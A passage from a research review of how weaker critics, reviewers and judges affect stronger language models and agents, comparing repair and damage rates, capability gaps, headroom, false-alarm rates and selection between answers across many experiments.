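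The value of delaying the critic depended on the task. When rollbacks were allowed only after the fifth step, Qwen scored 53% on HotPotQA, close to its best result with the critic but below the 57% it scored alone. On ALFWorld, Qwen scored 4.3% with the same delay and 5.8% without a critic, so waiting removed the benefit of rolling back.

### The content of the warning

The appended warning was a request to reconsider with no reason given, so its uninformative wording may have caused the harm. Vasudev and colleagues tested this on HotPotQA by removing the message and, separately, by making it more informative.

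Removing the text had little effect. Qwen's success rose from 49.7% to 52.0% without the appended warning and fell from 54.7% to 53.7% without the message that accompanied a rollback. GLM did about two points worse without the text under both methods. All these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

In the richer version, the agent's own model wrote a short explanation that took the task and the action into account. Qwen improved from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its 57.0% without a critic. MiniMax fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Vasudev and colleagues conclude that more sophisticated feedback can increase damage as easily as it increases repair.

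That conclusion is broader than the test supports. The prompt printed for the richer version contains an order to stop, the predicted probability of failure and a request for a different approach, but it doesn't identify a particular fault. The explanation also came from a model that had just been told to expect failure, rather than from a reviewer that had found an error. The experiment is therefore good evidence about alarms, but we can't infer much from it about critiques that give reasons.

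*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that messages pointing to the faulty part of an agent's action cut wrongful blocks to 2.9%, less than a third of the rate with generic interventions. The advantage shrank on unfamiliar kinds of task, where the rate was 13.2% with specific messages and 15.9% with generic ones.

### Would a more accurate critic solve the problem?

A critic that intervened only in runs that were going to fail could not spoil a success. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that, with perfect prediction of failure on HotPotQA, rollbacks would gain MiniMax 4.0 points instead of losing it about 26, and would gain GLM 4.7 and Qwen 7.7. The critic's accuracy therefore matters more for avoiding harm than the paper suggests when it emphasizes how each agent responds to interruption.

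Even perfect prediction can't produce a large gain. It reduces d to zero, so accuracy rises by p·r, and the figures above imply repair rates of only 11% to 18%. The maximum gain also shrinks as the agent gets stronger. At a repair rate of 15%, perfect prediction would add 6 points for an agent that fails 40% of the time, but only 1.5 points for one that fails 10%.

A larger critic didn't predict better either. Vasudev and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter critic with the same settings as the small one, and its AUROC was 0.905, compared with 0.936 for the small critic. The best of four versions reached 0.927. They attribute this to the narrow range of training data from only two benchmarks. They didn't let the larger critic intervene, so its effect on the agents is unknown. A frontier model might do better than both critics.

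Changing the rule for when the small critic intervened didn't make it helpful. With calibrated rollbacks on HotPotQA, Qwen scored below its 57% baseline at every threshold from 0.4 to 0.9, reaching at most 54%. At the usual threshold of 0.6, it scored 51% with the critic's rollbacks and 49% with equally frequent rollbacks at random moments, so most of the harm seems to have come from interrupting Qwen at all. The critic also interrupted far too often. MiniMax received an average of 2.7 interventions per task, out of a possible three, although it would have succeeded on 64% of the questions without them.

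Failure may also be the wrong thing to predict. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs with the same high probability of failure. Handing the task to a stronger model would save one, but nothing would save the other. An accurate failure score would be equally high for both. The decision to intervene should instead depend on the value of intervening minus the value of letting the agent continue.

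They measured that difference by replaying ALFWorld runs to the same point and trying every option: continue, hand over to an expert, or quit. Among runs with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. They then trained a controller to predict the value of intervening instead of the risk of failure, with everything else unchanged. On average, its choices scored 0.09 below the best available option, compared with 0.51 below before the change, on a scale where success is worth 1 and failure −1 before deductions.

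The advantage persisted in 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model. A controller trained on intervention outcomes handed over 35% of the tasks and succeeded on 45%, while one using failure scores handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. These results support better targeting, but the help came from a stronger model. Better targeting made little difference on two reasoning benchmarks when the only intervention was to have the same model check its answer and try again, which suggests that choosing when to intervene helps little if the critic has little to offer.

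Even a correct report of an error may be unnecessary, because the agent may recover without it. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents. The agents recovered without help from 54.8% of the errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% of those in web tasks, typically within two or three steps. On desktop tasks where every agent made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%. Correct warnings may therefore be unnecessary more often for stronger agents. Duan and colleagues did not test whether interventions would have disrupted these recoveries.

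Another experiment measured the harm done by a needless interruption. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) examined 93 runs that were certain to succeed if left alone. Refreshing the agent's view of its surroundings partway through lowered success by 6.45 points, even though the refresh contained no criticism. The same refresh appeared to help when the agent's view was out of date, but the estimate was too uncertain to be sure.

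It does seem possible to predict which failures an intervention can repair. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), stronger assistance rescued 14.1% of 5,003 cases in which Qwen3.5-9B had usually failed, and a classifier identified the rescuable cases with an AUROC of 0.945. But the classifier saw the completed attempt and its outcome. A reviewer of an unfinished run, or of an answer that nobody can check, doesn't know whether there is a failure to repair.

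### Choosing between finished attempts

A developer can let an agent finish twice and pick the better result instead of interrupting it. Both attempts remain intact, so a correct one is lost only if the selector picks the wrong one. Vasudev and colleagues recommend selection whenever the damage rate exceeds the repair rate. They calculated that a perfect selector would add 11.0 points for Qwen and MiniMax on HotPotQA and 6.7 for GLM, more than perfectly targeted rollbacks would.

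Choosing between attempts helps only if the selector can recognise the better one. When Vasudev and colleagues used the critic to choose between one successful and one failed attempt, it picked the successful one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. The total, 9 of 19, is no better than chance, though 19 cases are too few to judge the critic. Selection also requires a second complete run, which may use much more compute than a warning.

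An option that takes less computation is to decide beforehand whether to ask a model to revise its answer. In Zhang's experiments, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on reading questions from 80.8% to 72.3%. Using a classifier to decide from the first answer whether to revise it raised accuracy to 86.0%. On a test of causal reasoning, however, the classifier left Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy at 56.1%, while revising every answer raised it to 83.7%. Zhang describes these results as exploratory.

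### Estimating repair and damage

Vasudev and colleagues advise developers to run 50 to 100 tasks with and without the critic, estimate p, r and d, and use the critic only if p exceeds the threshold by a safe margin. With a strong agent, the difficulty is the opposite of the one with Qwen on ALFWorld. If the agent fails 5% of the time, 100 tasks contain only about five failures from which to estimate the repair rate. The damage rate, which matters most for a strong agent, is easier to estimate because successes are plentiful.

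Such estimates can easily go wrong, so the success rates are safer evidence. For MiniMax on HotPotQA and GAIA together, the paper lists 61 repairs and 62 losses, which would leave success almost unchanged, but success fell by more than 25 points on each benchmark.

Repair and damage rates estimated on one mixture of tasks may also predict accuracy poorly on another. Reitich measured these rates on arithmetic problems of five difficulty levels and used them to predict accuracy on new problems. Rates pooled across all levels gave an average error of 0.8 points when the new problems had the same mixture, but 7.1 points when they all came from one level. Using separate rates for each level reduced the 7.1-point error to 3.8 points.

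How often revision breaks correct work can also depend on what the reviewer supplies, so changing that requires a new estimate. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28. When the prompt also included material that Mistral generated to help, Llama broke 100 of the same programs.

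## The gap in ability between reviewer and model

A developer has to run a trial to learn the repair and damage rates, so an easier measurement that predicts harm would be useful. The obvious candidate is the *capability gap*, the stronger model's accuracy minus the reviewer's when each answers alone. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on the programming problems, this gap was 19.8 points.

Experiments are needed to tell whether a wide gap predicts harm. A reviewer that fails more problems will probably misjudge more solutions, which suggests that a wide gap is bad. But the gap measures how much worse the reviewer is at solving problems, and the argument for weak critique depends on finding a fault taking less skill than solving the problem.

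### Headroom

For two models that answer the same questions independently, Zhang and Shrestha define *headroom* as the share of questions that only the weaker model gets right. Headroom is the most that choosing between the two answers could add to the stronger model's accuracy.

A weaker reviewer is most likely to spoil the stronger model's answers to questions that only the stronger model gets right. The share of these questions is h + γ, where γ is the gap in accuracy and h is the headroom, the share of questions that only the reviewer gets right. This is because questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out when we subtract the reviewer's accuracy from the stronger model's.

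Headroom differs widely between two of Zhang and Shrestha's pairs in mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B are 1.3 points apart and have a headroom of 10.4%, so each model solves a similar number of problems that the other misses. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are 39.6 points apart and have a headroom of only 1.2%. If Llama-3.1-8B reviews Qwen3-8B, it could help correct a wrong answer on about one question in 80 and could spoil a right answer on about two in five.

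Let a be the share of the reviewer's right answers that reach the final version when only the reviewer was right, and let b be the share of the stronger model's right answers that review spoils when only the stronger model was right. On the questions where exactly one model is right,

change in accuracy = a·h − b·(h + γ)

This is positive only if

a / b > 1 + γ / h

For the two Llama models, the right-hand side is about 1.1, so the reviewer needs to be only slightly more likely to promote its own right answers than to spoil the other model's. For Llama-3.1-8B reviewing Qwen3-8B, it is 34. A reviewer with the same tendencies could therefore help in one pair and do serious harm in the other. The calculation leaves out questions that both models get right or both get wrong, where review can also change the answer.

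### Results from 48 pairs of models

Zhang and Shrestha tested 12 open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on 2,500 mathematics questions, 2,500 general knowledge questions, 832 programming tasks and 901 reasoning questions. A program graded all the answers. From these models they chose 48 pairs, 12 in each domain, with gaps in ability from 0.5 to 39.6 points. Each model in a pair was once the author and once the reviewer.

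In 22 pairs, accuracy was significantly lower when the weaker model reviewed than when the stronger model worked alone. It was significantly higher in 8 pairs and not clearly different in the other 18. On average, accuracy fell by 1.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.8).

Harm was more common when the gap was wide. Of the 13 pairs with a gap of at least 14 points, 10 lost accuracy, compared with 12 of the 35 closer pairs. On average, each additional 10 points of gap was associated with a further loss of 1.5 points, but the interval was 0.7 to 2.5, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The largest loss, 12 points, came when Llama-3.2-3B reviewed Qwen3-8B's code, at a gap of 17.8 points.

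A narrow gap is much less useful than a wide one for predicting the effect of review. In 26 pairs the models were less than 8 points apart, and 7 of these pairs gained from review while 7 lost, so a developer who knows only that two models are close in ability can't tell whether review will help.

The type of task also mattered. Zhang and Shrestha report how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurred before and after review, which is enough to calculate the repair rate, the damage rate and the share of wrong answers at which review would break even:

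| Domain | Wrong before review | Repair rate | Damage rate | Break-even share | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 29% | 4.4% | 3.7% | 45% | −1.3 |
| Knowledge | 39% | 10.4% | 6.4% | 38% | +0.1 |
| Code | 59% | 4.2% | 16.0% | 79% | −4.0 |
| Reasoning | 31% | 11.1% | 6.5% | 37% | −1.1 |

The loss was largest on code, even though code had by far the most wrong answers to repair. The weaker reviewers broke about one in six working programs and repaired about one in 24 failing ones. One likely reason is that a reviewer can preserve a correct multiple-choice answer by repeating a single letter, but can introduce errors in many places when it rewrites a program. Five of the 12 pairs gained on the knowledge questions, where the answer is a letter.

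### Why a wide gap costs more

The widely separated pairs had more questions that only the stronger model had answered correctly, but its answer was no more likely to be lost in review on any one of them. In pairs at least 14 points apart, such questions made up 30% of the total, and the stronger model's answer survived review 87% of the time. In closer pairs, the figures were 14% and 84%. Multiplying the share of questions by the rate of loss gives a loss of roughly 4 points of accuracy in the widely separated pairs and 2 in the closer ones.

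Among close pairs, the successful reviewers did well mainly by leaving the stronger model's right answers alone. When the reviewer alone would have been wrong, 92% of those answers survived in the pairs that gained, compared with 72% in the pairs that lost. The two groups had similar headroom (8.7% and 7.4%) and used a similar share of the reviewer's own right answers (23% and 25%).

Most weaker reviewers left the stronger model's work unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. When a weaker reviewer could solve a question that the stronger model had got wrong, the final answer was right only 17% of the time. The reviewer usually adopted the stronger model's mistake. In one test, Ministral-8B solved 22 mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B missed. When it reviewed its own solutions, it kept all 22 right answers. When it reviewed Qwen3-8B's solutions instead, it got all 22 problems wrong, and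 20 of its final answers were the same as Qwen3-8B's. Making a second pass can't explain the difference, because Ministral-8B made one in both cases.

These rates explain the average loss. A weaker reviewer passed its right answers on to the stronger model 17% of the time and spoiled the stronger model's right answers 15% of the time, so a / b was about 1.1. Given the average headroom and gap in these pairs, a / b needed to be about 2.4 to break even.

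Making the reviewer more independent doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and Shrestha tried an extra call in which the reviewer saw its own earlier answer beside the stronger model's and then wrote a final solution. On the mathematics and knowledge questions that only one of the two had answered correctly, the reviewer was right 58% to 62% of the time, depending on the order of the answers, compared with 71% in ordinary review and 73% for the stronger model alone. The reviewer recovered more of its own right answers, but it also returned to many wrong ones that it had avoided in ordinary review by deferring to the stronger model.

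Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, found that weak drafts can also sway strong reviewers. They gave a stronger model either a weaker model's program to review or an empty stub in the same format but with no solution. In both model pairs, the final programs were better when the reviewer started from the stub. When they swapped the roles, the stronger model's draft helped the weaker reviewer, as expected if reviewers tend to follow what they read. On multiple-choice questions, a weak draft made no significant difference to a strong reviewer, perhaps because an answer letter is easier to discard than a program.

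Zhang and Shrestha ran their main experiments on fairly small models, with the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning mode turned off. In a small check with reasoning turned on, three Qwen3 models reviewed one another's answers to 500 mathematics questions, and accuracy stayed within one point of the stronger model's in every author-reviewer pairing. The reviewers kept 47 of the 48 right answers that only the author had found. Damage may be much rarer among models that reason at length, but this check can't establish that, because all three models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on their own, leaving only tiny gaps in ability between them.

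### Choosing between independent answers

Zhang and Shrestha's selector picks between two independent answers and makes the same number of model calls as review. It did significantly better than review by the weaker model in 28 of the 48 pairs and significantly worse in none.

The selector can't get a question wrong when both models answer it correctly, whereas the weaker models' reviews turned such correct answers into wrong ones on 1.9% of all questions. The selector also has more room to improve accuracy. Across the pairs, always choosing the better of the two independent answers would have added 7.5 points to the stronger model's accuracy. Always choosing the better of the original answer and the one rewritten after the weaker model's review would have added only 2.8 points, because so many of the rewritten answers repeated the original mistakes.

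Unlike a selector, review can produce a right answer to a question that both models get wrong on their own. This happened on 1.4% of questions, which was not enough to make up for the right answers that review made wrong.

The actual selector raised accuracy by 1.2 points over the stronger model alone, about 15% of the gain from perfect selection. In code the gain was only 0.5 points and could have been chance. Still, the selector was significantly better than the stronger model alone in 19 pairs and worse in none, whereas review by the weaker model was better in 7 and worse in 21 on the same questions.

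The selector also needs to be trained on questions with known answers, in this case 1,000 on mathematics and knowledge. A simpler rule with no such training chose the answer whose words had the higher average probability according to the model that wrote it. That rule scored 3.7 points below the stronger model alone. A separate AI judge that read both answers did better, gaining 4.1 points.

Review by the weaker model used 2.6 times as much computation for reading and writing text as the stronger model alone, and selection used 1.9 times as much. Review uses more because the reviewer has to read the whole first answer. If writing a word costs four times as much as reading one, which is closer to how providers charge, the two methods cost almost the same.

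### Claude and GPT-5.5 as code reviewers

Xiang and colleagues studied one pair of much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and had each model review both its own programs and the other's. The table gives the counts for the 116 problems and the resulting rates.

| Author | Reviewer | Failing programs repaired | Working programs broken | Break-even share of failures | Actual share of failures | Pass rate before and after |
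|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12%) | 29% | 9% | 91.4% → 82.8% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 106 (3%) | 9% | 9% | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6%) | 7% | 28% | 71.6% → 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 (64%) | 6 of 83 (7%) | 10% | 28% | 71.6% → 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude repaired the same number of Claude's failing programs, so the whole difference between the two reviewers came from damage to programs that already worked. With only ten failing programs, the equal number of repairs may be a coincidence.

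The gap only partly explains the loss. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own programs, it broke 7% of the working ones, but the review still raised its score substantially because more than a quarter of the programs had failed to begin with. At the same rate, it would have broken about eight of Claude's programs and repaired three, so Claude's score would still have fallen.

Xiang and colleagues also suggest that Claude had already done much of the checking a reviewer could do. If so, the remaining errors would have been the hard ones to find. Claude took an average of 86 seconds to write a program, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5. The suggestion is only a guess, because Claude may have spent the extra time on something other than checking.

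The evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence for benefit. After correction for the number of comparisons, the p-value was 0.046 for the harm from GPT-5.5's review of Claude and 0.001 for the benefit from Claude's review of GPT-5.5. Some of the repairs were trivial. In one, Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test program from reading GPT-5.5's solution.

Even the successful combination did not beat Claude working alone. GPT-5.5's programs passed 89.7% of the time after Claude's review and cost $0.44 per problem, while Claude alone passed 91.4% for $0.23. In Zhang and Shrestha's 48 pairs, review by the stronger model raised accuracy by an average of 7.6 points over the weaker author alone, but left it 3.1 points below the stronger model alone. A developer with access to the stronger model would usually do better to have it write the answer.

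Both companies have since replaced these models with more capable ones, and *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) already used GPT-5.6 Sol as a critic, so the pass rates above are an outdated guide to which product should review which. But the relation between the author's accuracy and the value of review doesn't depend on these models.

### When the stronger model makes the revision

The experiments by Zhang and Shrestha and by Xiang and colleagues used review-and-rewrite, so the reviewer overruled the stronger model rather than persuading it. They don't test whether the stronger model would have accepted the same objections.

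The results are more favourable to weak reviewers in comment-and-revise, where the stronger model keeps control. Pan and colleagues separately varied the strength of the model that wrote a program, the model that commented on it and the model that revised it. Comments from weaker models were sometimes as effective as comments from stronger ones. Feedback followed by revision consistently improved results on two of the three sets of tasks, APPS and DS-1000. On MBPP, a set of short, fairly simple Python tasks, it mainly helped when a weaker model had written the program.

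The MBPP result is what one would expect if strong authors made few errors there and so had little to gain from review. It also shows that a weak reviewer can match a strong one without helping, if neither has anything useful to add.

Earlier work had mostly tested feedback from stronger reviewers to weaker models. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), GPT-3.5 repaired more of its programs when GPT-4 explained the errors than when it explained them itself. This showed the value of a stronger reviewer but left open how much performance drops with a weaker one.

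*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive comparison of reviewers. In it, each of 13 open-weight models taught every other model and itself on mathematics, programming, language puzzles and grid puzzles. The student had up to ten attempts at each task and received the teacher's comments after each failure.

Ability at the task did not reliably predict ability to teach it. When Cupiał and colleagues compared two teachers of the same student, the one that solved fewer tasks alone helped more in 29% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of task. The correlation between a teacher's rank as a solver and its rank as a teacher was 0.56 in programming and between 0.21 and 0.39 in other types of task (1 would be perfect agreement). Which student was in a pair explained at least 77% of the variation in how much the pair gained,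 while which teacher was in it explained at most 12%.

Teachers still helped. In mathematics, students averaged 43.9% after ten attempts without feedback, 48.6% with their own feedback, and 60.5% with feedback from the best teacher for each student. Picking the best of many teachers after the fact overstates the gain a developer could expect from choosing one in advance, but selection alone is unlikely to explain an improvement of almost 17 points over no feedback.

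This experiment can't measure how often weak teachers do damage. A program checked each attempt, and the exercise ended as soon as the student got the answer right, so no teacher ever commented on a right answer and the damage rate was zero by design. The results apply well to tasks where tests reliably identify failures, because a weak reviewer then only has to say something useful about an answer that is certainly wrong. Without such tests, the reviewer also has to recognise when an answer needs no change, and the weaker reviewers in the other experiments caused losses by failing to do this.

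A less able critic can be more helpful partly because it asks for changes the writing model can make. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes four writing tasks in which critiques from Qwen3-32B received higher ratings than those from Qwen3-8B, but the writing model followed them less closely. Qwen3-32B's critiques called for several coordinated changes or for information the writing model did not have. In one of the tasks, a martial-arts story, Qwen3-8B asked for local changes. The four cases were chosen because they show this pattern, so they don't establish how common it is. This advantage should also matter less when the writing model is more capable than the reviewer and can carry out whatever the reviewer asks.

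Mei and colleagues tested three critics for agents that write software: a GPT model, a Claude model and the agent's own model. The critic comments while the agent works, and the agent decides how to respond. The comments raised the success rate in 32 of 33 combinations of agent, benchmark and critic. This count leaves out combinations in which an agent could not solve any task, which happened on one benchmark. Stronger critics generally helped more. Yet on DeepSWE, a set of long engineering tasks, two of the agents gained 6.2 points from their own model's comments, at least as much as from Claude's. Mei and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the system around the critic, which screens each comment before delivery and follows up on it, rather than to the critic's knowledge.

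With a critic, stronger agents solved more tasks that they had never solved alone, but they also failed more often on tasks that they had always solved alone. Mei and colleagues suggest that stronger agents act on comments more readily, which increases the effect of both good and bad comments. If this holds generally, a stronger model's ability to revise well could make a mistaken reviewer more dangerous, even when the model is free to ignore the reviewer.

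A much weaker reviewer can still help when the stronger model revises. Jin and colleagues report that a reviewer with 40.0% accuracy on competition mathematics, almost 32 points below the model it reviewed, raised that model's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.0%. In Zhang and Shrestha's experiments, most gaps of about that size led to a loss. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that the danger of a wide gap depends heavily on which model writes the final answer.

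### A minimum ability for weak judges

A weaker model can also judge a stronger model's answer without revising it, for example to decide whether to reward the answer in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether such a judge does better when a second copy of the stronger model criticises the answer than when the judge hears only the stronger model's defence of it. Criticism improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, by 14 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. It made no significant difference in the other two. One of the three gains fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt.

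*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the experiments, describes a capability threshold that the judge must exceed to benefit from criticism. The size of the gap between the judge and the stronger model doesn't show where that threshold is. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of a set of grid puzzles, compared with 62.5% for the Gemini 3.1 Pro model it judged, yet it benefited from the criticism. The open model gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of a set of programming problems, compared with 68% for gpt-oss-120B, but it did not benefit.

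The pairings succeeded when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. When gpt-oss-20B had only a defence to read, it did its own checking in 82% of the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues examined, compared with 31% when a critic was present. In one case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero, but the judge rejected the objection because it wrongly believed the program treated zero as a special case. Neither the critic's advantage nor the judge's checking was present in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the experiments can't show whether a judge that checks carefully would gain from a critic no better than itself.

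## True and misleading critiques

A wide gap in ability makes a reviewer more likely to be mistaken, but it doesn't show what the mistake will be. A critique can contain up to three claims: that the answer has a fault, what the fault is, and how to correct it. Any of these can be false while the others are true.

Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, give a planning task that makes the differences easy to see. A visitor to San Francisco has to meet Ronald for 75 minutes between 9:30 and 11:30, and Nancy for 30 minutes between 11:15 and 12:00. A model proposed to see Ronald from 9:30 to 10:30 and Nancy from 10:50 to 11:20. The meeting with Ronald is 15 minutes too short, and the meeting with Nancy starts before she is free. A reviewer of this plan could go wrong in four ways:

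- A *false alarm* reports a fault that doesn't exist, such as "Ronald is not free at 9:30."
- A *true fault with a wrong remedy* would be "The meeting with Ronald is too short, so start it at 9:15." Ronald isn't free at 9:15.
- A *true but trivial remark* has no bearing on whether the answer is right, such as "The plan doesn't name the meeting places."
- A *missed fault* is an error that the reviewer fails to report. The smallest critic in the experiment, Qwen3-0.6B, noticed the short meeting with Ronald but not the problem with Nancy. Qwen3-32B noticed both.

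A critique is *misleading* if it moves the model towards a wrong answer, whether or not the critique is true. A false critique that the model ignores is therefore not misleading. A true critique can also fail to help. For example, if the model lengthens the meeting with Ronald but leaves the one with Nancy unchanged, the plan is still wrong.

### Can a weaker reviewer find real faults?

The argument for weak critique first assumes that a reviewer can find real faults in work it could not have produced. Two early OpenAI experiments tested how well people do this, with and without help from a model.

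In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022), people looked for faults in summaries, some of which contained a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. People working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and those who also saw up to eight critiques from a language model found it 45% of the time. The summaries' writers judged 73% of the criticisms valid when people worked alone and 71% when they had help, so people found more flaws with little increase in the share of invalid criticisms. They could discard bad suggestions, which mattered because the model had to criticize even perfect summaries.

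In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise programs. Contractors hid subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors did, even though those reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about fifty minutes on a review. It also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than they did. Contractors who edited its critiques invented fewer faults than CriticGPT alone. The critics that invented bugs most often also tended to catch the most real ones, so the number of bugs a reviewer catches is a poor measure of its quality unless one also counts its false alarms.

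In both experiments, the critic was roughly as capable as the author and helped by pointing out faults that people had missed. However, Saunders and colleagues found that critiques written by people were substantially more helpful than their model's. The experiments are good evidence that a capable critic can help a person. They are mixed evidence for premise 1, because unaided people found some real faults but missed most of the planted ones.

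*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly how well weak reviewers judge the work of stronger models. Fifteen models answered questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and each then judged answers from all fifteen. Reviewers accepted more wrong answers when a stronger model had written them. They also rejected more right answers when the problem was hard. When strong models wrote the answers, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful as a reviewer than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because neither helped much. Saunders and colleagues had similarly found that faults in larger models' summaries were harder to criticise, even among summaries in which people had found a fault.

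Checking does seem to be easier than doing in some fields. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on difficult open-ended mathematics, had three models judge the individual steps of their own solutions. It reports that they consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A reviewer that approved every step would be right as often as the author was, so a higher score means that the models flagged more wrong steps than correct ones. But each model checked its own work, and a weaker model might not do as well checking a stronger one's.

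Some small reviewer models find almost no errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into copies of 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. Two small open models designed for reviewing papers found less than 3% in either field. Training one of them on about 79,000 conference reviews evidently taught it to write reviews but not to find errors.

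Premise 1 therefore holds for some weaker reviewers on some tasks, but it is less likely to hold as the author improves, because the remaining errors are harder to find.

### How often reviewers raise false alarms

A reviewer that finds real faults is of limited use if it also finds imaginary ones. The most recent measurements come from *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), which tested 12 models as reviewers of Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each of the 114 circuits in the test has a correct and a faulty version. The reviewer sees one version at a time, cannot simulate it, and must decide whether it meets the specification.

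Eleven of the 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty versions, but they rejected anywhere from 2% to 59% of the correct ones. The table shows five of the reviewers. The last two columns give the share of each reviewer's rejections that would be false alarms, calculated from these rates, if half of the designs were faulty, as in the test, or if only 5% were, as might be the case with a strong author.

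| Reviewer | Faulty designs accepted | Correct designs rejected | False share of rejections, half faulty | False share of rejections, 5% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 2% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 12% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 23% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 37% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 36% | 91% |

GPT-5.4's objections would be true about three times in four with the weaker author and about one time in seven with the stronger one, although its skill is the same. As an author improves, a reviewer has fewer real faults to report and more correct work to object to. The last column is probably optimistic, because most of the faulty designs came from Qwen2.5-Coder models, and a stronger author's errors would be harder to catch.

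Mahmud found three common causes of false alarms. Reviewers misapplied the rules of the language, invented requirements that were not in the specification, and objected to legal constructs. Asking a reviewer five times and taking the majority verdict did not help, because all five verdicts were the same for more than 90% of designs. Having the reviewer write its reasoning before its verdict helped the weaker models considerably. With this change and an instruction to trace the circuit step by step, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it raised fewer false alarms.

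A reviewer can also correctly reject an answer but give a false reason, and a test that counts only verdicts would record this as a success. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41% of them. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a circuit whose reset worked incorrectly, but both objected to a legal construct and neither mentioned the reset.

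Some reviewers err on the side of acceptance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of automatic checking, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a mathematics test and rejected 16.2% of right ones. It also cites a specialised mathematics model that erred the other way, accepting 2.0% of wrong answers and rejecting 39.2% of right ones.

When Zubeldia and colleagues gave AI reviewers scientific papers with no inserted errors, fewer than 10% of the objections from most systems were clearly false. This figure is a share of objections rather than of correct papers, so it isn't comparable with Mahmud's rejection rates. The leading systems' objections to the mathematics were false much more often, 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. In *PRISM* (2026), another test of AI paper reviewers, about 4% to 16% of the flaws reported were imaginary, depending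 on the system, but all of these were minor.

People who review a model they believe to be good may have the opposite problem. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always, and let them research its answers online. The participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Such reviewers would rarely spoil a right answer but would leave many wrong ones uncorrected.

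### Weak critics and stronger models

The experiment by Jin and colleagues comes closest to testing whether true critiques help a stronger model and false ones hurt it. Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) criticised answers from Phi-4 (14 billion) on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and the instruction-following tasks of IFEval. Qwen3-1.7B criticised answers from Qwen3-8B on 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The stronger model wrote up to 16 answers to each question and revised each answer using its own separate critique.

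The results use a measure called *pass@k*, the share of questions for which at least one of the first k answers is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy with one answer per question.

For the two Phi models, Jin and colleagues also reused critiques. They gave Phi-4 one of the first k critiques with each of the k first answers. Where such critiques existed, the "best" critique was one that had turned a wrong answer right, and the "worst" was one that had turned a right answer wrong. A "random" critique could be any of the k.

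| Test | Critique | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | None | 50.5% | 74.7% | 83.8% |
| | One for each answer | 52.0% | 77.3% | 90.4% |
| | Best, reused | 51.5% | 80.3% | 92.4% |
| | Random, reused | 52.0% | 72.2% | 87.4% |
| | Worst, reused | 51.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| IFEval | None | 61.6% | 72.3% | 77.8% |
| | One for each answer | 72.1% | 84.6% | 90.8% |
| | Best, reused | 73.8% | 86.0% | 90.9% |
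| | Random, reused | 71.3% | 83.0% | 88.5% |
| | Worst, reused | 68.3% | 81.6% | 88.0% |
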